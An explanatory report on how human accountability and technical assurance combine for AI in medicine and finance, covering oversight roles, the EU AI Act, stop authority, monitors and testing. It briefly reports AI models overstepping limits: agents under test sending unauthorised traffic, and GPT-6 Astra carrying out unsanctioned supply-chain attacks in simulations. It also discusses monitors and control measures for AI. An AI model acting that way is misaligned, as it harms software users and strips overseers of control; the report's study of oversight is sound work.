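# How human accountability affects technical AI assurance in medicine, finance and aviation

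## What AI assurance and human accountability are

AI assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Human accountability is a person's duty to explain a decision about such a system to someone who can judge the decision and impose consequences. Regulators in medicine, finance and aviation ask for both.

Technical assurance can detect a fault without anyone being responsible for acting on it, as in this invented case. A hospital uses an AI tool to flag bleeding on head scans, and a second program, a monitor, compares the tool's flags with the radiologists' final reports. One weekend, a software update to the scanner changes the images slightly, the tool starts to miss small bleeds, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, but it goes to a mailbox that the vendor set up during installation. The tool runs for eleven more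 days because the vendor assumes that the hospital reads the mailbox, the hospital's IT department assumes that the vendor does, and the radiologists have never heard of the monitor.

### Assurance and its evidence

The term "assurance" came from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. A system's developers, the organisations that use it (deployers) and outside firms can all do this work. Outside firms bring independence, but they rely on their clients for access. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), they may need the training data, the model itself or details of how the client manages it, and clients sometimes withhold these for commercial reasons.

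Technical evaluation is the part of assurance that tests or analyses the AI system itself. For the hospital's tool, that could mean running it on several thousand scans with known diagnoses and counting the misses. The results go into an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital's case would include a step like "if performance drops, the monitor will raise an alarm and staff will withdraw the tool". Engineers can test whether the monitor raises the alarm, but whether staff then withdraw the tool depends on people, rotas and mailboxes. That claim needs organisational assurance, which is evidence that the people and procedures around a system can do what the safety case relies on them to do.

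The two kinds of evidence overlap because technical controls contain human choices. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models, gives an example. A program checks a chatbot's answer to a clinical question against a set of guidelines and scores, from 0 to 1, how far the guidelines support the answer's claims. If the score falls below a threshold, the program sends the answer to a human reviewer. Suppose the guidelines support three of the answer's four claims, giving a score of 0.75. The answer would go to a reviewer if the threshold were 0.85, but not if it were 0.70. Tests on labelled examples can measure how many missed errors and false alarms each threshold produces, but a person has to decide how many false alarms one missed error is worth. *LAAF* therefore treats the threshold as an accountability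 decision that needs a recorded justification.

### Human oversight

Human oversight means monitoring by people who are meant to be able to correct, override or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure. By that standard, the hospital had no human oversight to detect a drop in its tool's performance, whatever it had promised in its policy documents.

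The paper's worked example is a head-scan tool, with human oversight divided by timescale. A radiologist corrects the AI's finding for one patient in real time. Someone else watches for drift over many patients and can have the system retrained or redesigned. A compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. Responding to the unread alarm was part of the second role. Even careful radiologists could still have missed a pattern that emerges only over hundreds of scans.

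Effective oversight takes more than assigning a person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from a philosophical account and connects each to the design of the overseer's work. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do. The overseer also needs self-control, which means acting autonomously and staying attentive, and the intention to do the job well. An employer can check the first two conditions fairly easily. Attention is harder to check, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking.

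Chaturvedi and colleagues found that much of the research refers to human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. They also found that researchers argue for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

If a patient is harmed by a missed bleed and the family asks who was responsible, the question has at least four answers. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

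The broadest sense is causing the outcome. Porter and colleagues count anything as a cause if it is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By this definition, the scanner update, the tool's error and the unread mailbox are all causes.

The hospital's problems start with who has the task of watching the mailbox. *What's my role?* (2024) lists typical failures in assigning duties, such as a duty that nobody holds, that two parties hold, or that nobody communicated to its holder. Porter and colleagues also ask that a role be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Naming a radiologist to watch the mailbox would give the duty a holder on paper, but a radiologist who reads emergency scans all weekend cannot also do that.

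Being answerable means having to give reasons and accept a judgement on them. Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally to blame for an outcome only if they helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen it and fell short of a standard of care. Legal liability has its own tests. In negligence, the usual basis for liability in common-law countries, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers.

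So causation is normally necessary for blame or liability, but never sufficient. An exception is vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer contributed nothing to it. On this account, software can be responsible only in the first two senses. It can cause things and have tasks, but it has no moral or legal duties. If the hospital gave the mailbox to another program, that program would take over the task, but people would still have the duties.

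### Accountability as a relation

Much writing on AI takes its definition of accountability from a study of European Union institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). The paper defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

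Bovens's definition deliberately excludes transparency and control. If the hospital published the monitor's error rates on its website, that would be transparency, since no particular body would have to examine them. A director's order to switch the tool off would be control, because nobody would have to justify anything. Consequences can be mild or informal, such as bad publicity, and they can include a veto over the actor's decision. Bovens requires only that they be possible, even if the forum never imposes any. Accountability concerns past conduct, but it can also affect safety beforehand, because people who expect questions may change what they do.

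The forum need not be the party that delegated the work. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) treats these as separate roles because, in healthcare, different organisations fill them and forums exist at several levels. A hospital board may delegate scan reading to the radiology department, while a regulator or a court judges the department's work. When several forums apply different criteria to the same conduct, Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The reverse is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should explain it.

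Sign-off is a recorded decision by an identified person that a system may be released, used or changed. It is one response to the problem of many hands, because it settles in advance who will have to explain the outcome. However, the person who signs may have little influence over that outcome and may take the blame for a wider failure, a position the literature calls a moral crumple zone.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the relation to AI. A forum questions a responsible party about the system, discusses the answers and can impose a sanction, and the process ought to lead to changes in the AI. Kun's example of failure is the Houston school district, which rated teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings to help decide dismissals and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached its results. The teachers won in court about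 a decade after the district introduced it. The court was a forum with real power throughout, but the district could not have explained the ratings to it.

Kun's example of success is a modest one, a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates by algorithm. The auditors checked, among other things, whether the company correctly tested its models against the four-fifths rule, under which the hiring rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-hired group. The company passed. It had cooperated in the audit and had secured 30 days to fix any problem before publication, which was the only sanction. This is a weak form of accountability under Bovens's definition, which includes voluntary audits and informal consequences. For stronger consequences, other mechanisms have to make use of the test results. *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), from the US National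 Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), names liability rules, regulatory enforcement and markets that reward trustworthy systems.

### From developer to regulator

The hospital's tool passes through several organisations, and at each one there are points where someone can sign off on it, give a second opinion or stop it. Stop authority here means the recognised power to halt a system or its release without first getting others' agreement.

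| Who | Sign-off | Independent review | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release of a version for a stated use | Testers outside the product team, or an outside firm | Withhold or withdraw the version |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Start of use on site, and each later change | Safety committee or external auditor | Suspend use on site |
| User (the radiologist) | Report on one patient | Senior radiologist who audits a sample | Disregard the output for that patient |
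| Regulator | Approval, where the law requires it | Inspection of the evidence | Order a suspension or withdrawal |

Real chains are more complicated. Chaturvedi and colleagues add integrators, which are firms that build prompts, data sources and interfaces around another company's model. They also note that developers update models after release and deployers change the data and instructions around them. The system may therefore change within a week of a regulator's inspection, and a signed approval can become outdated without anyone noticing.

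The head of radiology may have the right to suspend the tool while only the vendor's engineers know how to remove it from the imaging workflow. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, accepts that different actors can hold the authority and the ability to stop an agent, provided that the law connects the two. For example, a regulator could order a company to use a switch that the law already requires it to maintain. The command also needs authentication, because an agent that obeys anyone who seems authorized can be hijacked, and the stopping mechanism should work independently of the agent.

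### The EU AI Act as an illustration

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these ideas legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit assessment and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the developer a "provider".

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The Commission's *Article 17* text, on quality management, requires the provider to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Financial institutions can meet most of the quality-management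 duty under *Article 17* by following their existing governance rules, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use. Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that oversight rules have to bind both providers and deployers, because a stop button needs someone to press it and that person can do little if the provider did not design the system for intervention.

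The Act also requires the provider to draw up and sign a declaration of conformity for each high-risk system and keep it for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity*. The declaration states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility, according to the Act's text at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

If Article 26 had applied, the hypothetical hospital would have breached it by assigning nobody to oversee the AI. But compliance might not have saved the patient, because the article requires "necessary support" for overseers without setting a staffing level or a time limit for answering an alarm.

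Articles 14, 17 and 26 do not apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

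### Order and weight

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. The paper argues that institutional control depends on technical control, and that technical control offers little protection without institutional control. The hospital fits this account well because its monitor worked but the institution failed. However, the incident analysis in *The Law of Stop* found that where the harm was physical or the system was an agent, the capacity to stop was usually missing, rather than the authority.

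People who accept both observations can still disagree about what to do. Some would assign responsibility before relying on any test, because someone has to be responsible for thresholds and stopping rules. Others would put most of their effort into technical evaluation, because nobody can sensibly answer for a risk that nobody has measured. Sceptics of sign-off doubt that it adds safety and suspect that it mainly decides who takes the blame. Which step must come first is a separate question from which contributes more to safety, since an organisation may have to name a responsible person before it tests anything and still get most of its safety from the tests.

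## The case for settling who is responsible first

A monitor's alarm protects people only if someone with the power to act on it responds. Those who favour settling responsibility first argue that an organisation should choose that person before it asks how accurate its AI system is. Until then, it does not know how much accuracy it needs or what will happen when the system falls short.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make the fullest case for settling responsibility first. They wrote in October 2026, weeks after the leaders of the largest AI laboratories had said publicly that the technology was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Most of their proposals are directed at those laboratories, but they ask the same questions of the hospitals, banks and factories that use AI, because they expect any harm to occur there first.

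### Three questions and what counts as an answer

Under this definition, people control a system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop the action in time to make a difference. They must also be held accountable if they fail to do so. A right only to warn, audit or recommend does not count as control.

The questions follow from this definition. Who inside the organisation can refuse to approve a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? Hospitals do not build AI with AI, but they have a similar problem if a vendor updates a tool faster than they can test it.

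Rosenbacke and colleagues expect many organisations to reply with fluent statements of support, so they set minimum requirements for an answer. It must name a person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title, and give the date the arrangement took or will take effect and a number that somebody else can measure. It must also describe a way to stop the system that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. "We maintain robust clinical oversight" meets none of these requirements. A hospital would meet them if it reported that Dr Osei has had the power to suspend the scan tool since 1 March, used it in a drill that an outside auditor watched, and changed two of last year's nine threshold decisions after a colleague objected.

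They most want to know how many decisions changed after a challenge. A count of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops may mean that the supervisor is vigilant or that earlier controls are weak.

### Three measures and how they can fail

To make such answers possible, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record names the decision-maker and sets out the evidence, any challenge and what became of it, and whether anyone can still reverse the decision. It covers early choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because these can make a release almost inevitable. An AI agent would also need a named owner and an expiry date. Challengers' names stay confidential so that junior staff can object safely, but the record names any manager who overrides a warning.

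The record will achieve little if staff log objections only afterwards, when it is too late to change anything, or if a bad record has no consequences. Too much personal exposure is also a danger, because it pushes people towards the decision that is easiest to defend. A surgeon, for example, may keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The proposed remedy is to judge whether a decision was reasonable given the information available, whatever the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that this only reduces the problem.

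They would also put a supervisor inside each laboratory. The supervisor would have an employee's access, funding that the laboratory does not control, and authority to stop any action on a short published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. Some laboratories have promised outside evaluators the access, but not the funding or the authority. Expertise alone would not be enough, as with effective challenge in banking, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The supervisor could still end up powerless if exceptions to its access grow, if the conditions for a stop are so extreme that nothing meets them, or if the laboratory decides who works on the supervisor's team. A supervisor may also have power and not use it. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many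 of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Finally, each laboratory would publish how long it took to build each new generation of model and how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had defined in advance. The figures are meant to reveal "review debt", in which a laboratory starts on the next model with unanswered questions about the last. No particular ratio between the two times signals danger, so each laboratory would say beforehand which checks it must finish before the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect laboratories to game the figures as soon as they matter, which they could do by starting the building clock late or declaring a shallow review complete. Their evidence on timing is one incident at OpenAI. In May 2026, engineers there noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but they understood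 its wider significance only after an audit in July.

There is little evidence for the package as a whole. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty precedents, from football referees to bank capital ratios, but describe them as illustrations, not as evidence that such arrangements would transfer to AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that laboratories publish their answers, which each can do alone. Giving an outsider the power to stop anything would take a contract, and they think only a law would hold an unwilling company to it.

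### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The position has firmer support in safety engineering. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that accidents result from inadequate control and may involve no failed part, whereas engineers have usually explained an accident as a chain of failures.

One of the paper's examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer was beginning to increase the flow of cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low flow, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component, including the software, had done what its designers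 specified.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. To succeed, a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a model of how that process works, and feedback on its current state. In the invented hospital, where the monitor sent its alarm to a mailbox nobody read, the radiologists had a goal and could have disregarded the tool's output, but they lacked feedback, so their model of the tool was wrong from the weekend of the scanner update.

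The same loop repeats at every level. Legislators constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and managers constrain operators, while reports of what is happening travel back up. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) adds management terms to the loop: the controller has a responsibility, its authority is the set of actions it can take, and feedback provides at least part of its accountability. Even a good sensor does not create a loop if nobody has the responsibility.

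Such gaps are most likely where two controllers' responsibilities meet. Leveson describes a steelworks where a signal showing transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each expected the other to repair it. A Milstar satellite was lost because its launch rocket's software used wrong data. Nobody had tested the software with that data because everyone assumed someone else was doing it. The hospital and its vendor made the same mistake about the mailbox.

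The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands shows how technical and organisational controls can fail together. After a maintenance stop, operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and gas built up. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. Leveson notes that all of these devices worked as designed until the reactor burst. Organisational failures explain why the technical tests were not repeated. Shell did not properly follow its own procedures for managing changes such as the one to the catalyst, and inspectors mostly checked that the procedures existed on paper.

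*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from this tradition to study a generic AI laboratory, pieced together from companies' safety frameworks and other public documents. The documents describe a power to pause or restrict a model without identifying who has it. They specify four automatic controls, such as limits on access, but not who writes the rules those controls enforce. They name someone who can expand a model's deployment, but nobody who can cut it back. Laboratories may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly, so these are gaps in the public record and not necessarily in practice.

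In *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common accuracy score, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) conclude that, for AI in general, good test results are necessary but cannot establish safety on their own, because accidents also arise from how models, people and organisations interact.

Some direct evidence suggests that this approach finds hazards that others miss. Leveson reports a comparison of two teams at a fertiliser plant. One used HAZOP, the process industry's usual method of hazard analysis, and recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The other team, less than half the size, used Leveson's method and anticipated the fire's causes. Neither team knew about the fire. The evidence comes from a single plant and was reported by the method's inventor. The comparison also supports searching for missing controls, not naming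 people.

Leveson is wary of blaming accidents on named individuals. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo. The flight computer selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft towards mountains. An investigator could blame the pilot for not checking, but the approach chart identified Rozo as "R" when the computer did not, the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers, and no single international standard covered the navigation databases. Investigators who stop at the first person they can blame may learn too little to prevent the next accident.

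The theory therefore supports giving people clear tasks, powers and information, but it gives much less support to the idea that having someone to blame makes a system safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this concern by saying that the purpose of naming a responsible person is to stop decisions disappearing into committees, not to make one person answer for a whole institution.

### How a good monitor can prevent little harm

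A monitor can detect most of an AI system's dangerous outputs while staff stop far fewer of them. In an invented example, a monitor detects 95% of dangerous outputs. Staff read 60% of those alerts in time, correctly judge 80% of the alerts they read, and act on 70% of those they judge correctly. Each percentage applies only to cases that passed the earlier steps, so multiplying all four gives the share of dangerous outputs that staff stop, about 32%.

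| Change | Calculation | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 32% |
| Detection rises to 99% | 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 33% |
| Detection becomes perfect | 1.00 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 34% |
| Action rises to 95% | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 | 43% |
| Detection rises to 99%, but extra alerts cut timely reading to 50% | 0.99 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 28% |

Even with a perfect monitor, two-thirds of the dangerous outputs would still cause harm. The comparison slightly favours action, which had 25 percentage points to gain while detection had only four. The share of dangerous outputs stopped rises in proportion to whichever link improves, so improving the weakest links can raise it the most. If the monitor detected only 30% of dangerous outputs, the same staff would stop 10%, and raising detection to 95% would more than triple that share. The calculation therefore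 favours work on the human links only where the monitor is already good.

The model also assumes that an organisation can adjust each link separately. A more sensitive monitor often raises more false alarms, which the model does not count. Staff who face more alerts may read fewer of them in time, as in the table's last row. Carlucci and colleagues describe how pressure for productivity can weaken several controls together, as exceptions pile up and the volume of work exceeds what reviewers can handle. If this weakening cut every link by a tenth of its value, the total would fall from 32% to 21%.

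More fundamentally, the model assumes that danger comes in separate outputs that someone can catch. At the English reactor, there was no faulty output to flag. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities for individual components, sometimes accepted on the manufacturer's word, and dismiss the result as negligible. The model's calculation illustrates how protection disappears, but it could not estimate the risk at a real hospital.

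### What someone has to decide before a test

Suppose the hospital's tool misses 3% of bleeds. If a radiologist promptly reads every scan anyway, the tool is an extra check and 3% may be acceptable. If the tool decides which scans can wait until morning, those misses could kill people. Testing can't determine how the tool should be used, so before a result can count as a pass or a fail, someone has to decide what the tool is for, how much risk is acceptable and what threshold follows from that. Someone also has to decide who will receive the result.

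The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows this order in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations can perform them in any order once a governance structure is in place. Most would "map" the system's context next, which includes documenting its intended purpose and the organisation's risk tolerance. "Measure" then includes showing that the remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) does not set an acceptable level of risk. Where no guidelines exist, an organisation has to define a reasonable tolerance before it can use the framework to manage risk.

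Deciding early also makes it harder to cheat. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to clinical trials, where researchers register in advance what will count as success so that they cannot change it to suit the result. Leveson writes that when safety checks come at the end of a project, a redesign would cost so much that people are under pressure not to find major problems, and assurance becomes a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that assurance work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe.

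Cockburn (2026) applies similar reasoning to legal liability in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, an article for the trade body techUK. Nobody can assign responsibility after an accident unless the system's designers provided for clear decision rights, evidence that auditors can check, and controls that still work under stress. Medicine is unavoidably complex, but organisations add to the complexity through vague handovers and undocumented connections between systems. Cockburn proposes mapping responsibilities to match who can change what. A map that made the head of radiology responsible for a threshold that only the vendor could alter would be wrong from the start, and a lawsuit after a patient's death would come too late to correct it.

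The order need not be rigid. NIST says that the process should be iterative, and organisations often learn from tests what they should have asked. A hospital might decide to tolerate 1% of missed bleeds, discover that its own radiologists miss 4%, and reasonably reconsider its tolerance. It matters that someone with the authority to change the tolerance does so openly, and not because the tool failed.

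### Who controls an automatic block

If relying on people to act loses two-thirds of the available protection, a designer might prefer to remove them from the chain. Leveson's theory allows this because it does not require a controller to be human. In the example, a program that automatically blocked everything the monitor flagged would stop 95% of the dangerous outputs instead of 32%. Where AI agents act faster than people can respond, automatic blocking might be the only control that works in time.

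But such a block still depends on people. As Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". People decide what the block should catch and how many harmless outputs it may stop, and they have to update it when the scanner or the model changes. They can also switch it off, and busy staff will ask for that when it interrupts good work.

Industrial plants have had trouble with all of these tasks. Shell configured Moerdijk's control system for normal running, so it gave operators little help during the restart and did not halt the process when the pressure became unsafe. Before the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery in the United States, managers had put off maintenance, and some alarms and level sensors did not work. Before the catastrophic 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India, economic pressure led the company to turn off refrigeration, one of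 the plant's protections. Leveson cites all three as cases where safety equipment was present but inadequately controlled.

An imperfectly managed block could still be worth having. If the hospital switched it off a fifth of the time, and nothing else caught the dangerous outputs in those periods, the block would stop 76% of all dangerous outputs, far better than 32%. The hospital would know this only if someone recorded when the block was off. The objection therefore shows that a person need not act on every alert, but it does not show that the hospital can do without identified people responsible for the block.

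### Necessary, first or sufficient

Three claims about human responsibility are easy to confuse: that safe use of AI requires it, that it must come before testing, and that it is enough to make a system safe.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) makes the most formal argument that people are necessary. It considers whether a monitor that reads only an AI system's own record can certify that the system is still pursuing its authorised goal. If two runs leave identical records but the system drifted from the goal in only one of them, the monitor must give both the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. More monitors reading the same record would not help. Similarly, a bibliography entry for an invented paper can look just like one for a real paper, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. Li and colleagues call any point at which outside information or judgement enters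 the system an "anchor".

This proves that some judgements need outside information, but not that a person has to supply it. A program could search the literature, and Li and colleagues accept that programs can do routine checking. Their conclusion about people also depends on the premise that, if a system is meant to serve people, the authority to set and revise its goals must trace back to people or institutions. Most readers would probably grant this premise, which makes human judgement necessary for setting purposes and standards, but it does not show that a named individual must sign every decision or face a penalty.

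The claim that responsibility must come first holds in the narrower sense that a test cannot produce a pass or a fail until someone has set a purpose and a tolerance. Engineers can still find a fault before then. Li and colleagues also recommend a different order of design, which starts with identifying what information a judgement needs, then deciding who checks and how often, and only then specifying who may revise the goal. However, they assume throughout that someone has already authorised a goal.

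None of these arguments shows that responsibility is sufficient, and the mathematics in *The Ineliminable Anchor* suggests why. If each step of a task is correct with a probability of at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct, then all L steps in a run are correct with a probability of at least p^L. If p is 0.95 and the target for each run is 50%, L can be at most 13, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. Li and colleagues assume for illustration that each check leaves correct work alone and corrects an existing error 99% of the time. The chance that at least one of the eight leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8%. That result relies heavily on the 99%, because if each check corrected an error only 32% of the time, as in the invented chain, the minimum chance that all eight succeed would fall from 96% to 4%.

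Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that settling responsibility is enough either. They assume that monitoring, testing and reliable shutdown are the other half of the work. Even a competent human check may come too late, and people do not always use the powers they have. Moerdijk had change procedures and government inspectors, and FINMA had the power to intervene at Credit Suisse.

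## The case for relying mainly on technical evaluation

Before the explosion at Moerdijk, many people were partly responsible for safety, and everyone believed that the chemical they were heating could not react with the catalyst. A test of the new catalyst would probably have shown that they were wrong. This kind of mistake is the best argument for relying mainly on technical evaluation, because someone can have full authority to stop a system and still be wrong about what it does.

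The strongest version of this case is that most of the available safety comes from measuring a system well and building automatic protections around it, and that a conscientious reviewer cannot make up for a missing test. Few supporters go that far. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from a non-profit that AI developers support, calls rigorous testing "essential for building trust in AI systems" and for using them safely. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 of the most capable AI systems, says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

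### Why measure the system itself

A test can reveal behaviour that nobody designed and no manager would think to ask about. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, in simulations. The model did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, and a reviewer reading the design documents would have found no mention of the behaviour.

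Evaluators can also repeat a test and compare the results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes running the same hacking challenges on that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top tier. Without these tests, an experienced reviewer might have sensed that the new model was better, but not how much better or where it still failed.

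Technical evaluation is also less affected by fatigue, since a scoring program applies the same rule to every answer. Conflicts of interest are harder to remove because the company that wants to sell a system often helps to choose the tests. One remedy is to use test data that the developer has never seen. NIST began a programme of this kind in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

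### Performance testing

To test the hypothetical hospital's scan tool, evaluators would first state what it is for, such as flagging bleeds on adults' emergency head scans. They would collect scans from patients and scanners similar to the hospital's, and have several radiologists agree on the correct answer for each scan. Then they would run the tool, count its misses and false alarms, and calculate how much chance could have affected the counts.

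Suppose the tool misses 3 of 100 bleeds. The observed rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 1% to 8.5%. If it misses 30 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 2% to 4%. A hospital that tolerates a miss rate of up to 5% could accept the tool after the larger test but not after the smaller one. Evaluating language models requires more complex statistics, partly because some test questions are much harder than others. NIST tried one such method on 22 models and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

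A large sample doesn't help if the scans are unrepresentative. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense, that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, so testers may miss uncommon situations. Even a perfect test before the hospital's scanner update would not have revealed the fault that followed it. Kapusta's team therefore makes any declaration of assurance depend on continued monitoring and retesting.

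The methods are also new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Adversarial testing

Performance tests estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers assume an attacker with particular goals and abilities, then search for inputs that make the system fail. The developer fixes each weakness the testers find, and the testers try again.

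Kapusta and colleagues explain why separate teams can miss such weaknesses. Penetration testers may check a robot's software for known flaws while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. The robot can pass both reviews without anyone asking whether a falsified sensor signal could make it move dangerously.

The same approach can expose accidental failures. By altering the contrast and noise of known scans, testers at the hospital might have found the weakness before the scanner update exposed it. Although one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there is none, because someone with more time or skill may still find one.

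### Formal verification

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, even if that range contains infinitely many inputs.

Take an invented insulin pump that calculates a dose from a glucose reading *g*:

dose = 0.5 × max(0, *g* − 6) − 0.2 × max(0, *g* − 8)

Real neural networks combine many units of this "max(0, …)" type. Suppose the engineers want to prove that the dose never exceeds 3 units when *g* is between 4 and 12. In that range, *g* − 6 is at most 6, so the first term is at most 3. The second term can only lower the dose, so the dose can't exceed 3. This proves the limit for the whole range without testing individual readings.

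This method overestimates the largest dose. The true maximum is 2.2 units, when *g* is 12, but the calculation bounds each term separately and doesn't account for both being large at the same time. If the limit were 2.5 units, the pump would meet it, but this method couldn't prove that. The overestimate tends to grow in large networks, and more exact methods can take too long to run.

Stating the property is often the harder problem. "Never more than 3 units" is easy to write as mathematics, but "notices every bleed" is not, since no formula defines a bleed in terms of pixels. A proof about the pump also assumes that the glucose sensor is accurate and that 3 units is a safe limit for the patient. Kapusta and colleagues write that modern machine learning typically has no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. Some researchers hope to change that with "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches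 that aim for quantitative safety guarantees.

### Runtime monitors and trusted backups

When engineers can't prove that a complex system is safe, they can sometimes surround it with simpler parts that they can prove are safe. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system as it operates and switches control to a simpler, trusted controller before the situation becomes dangerous.

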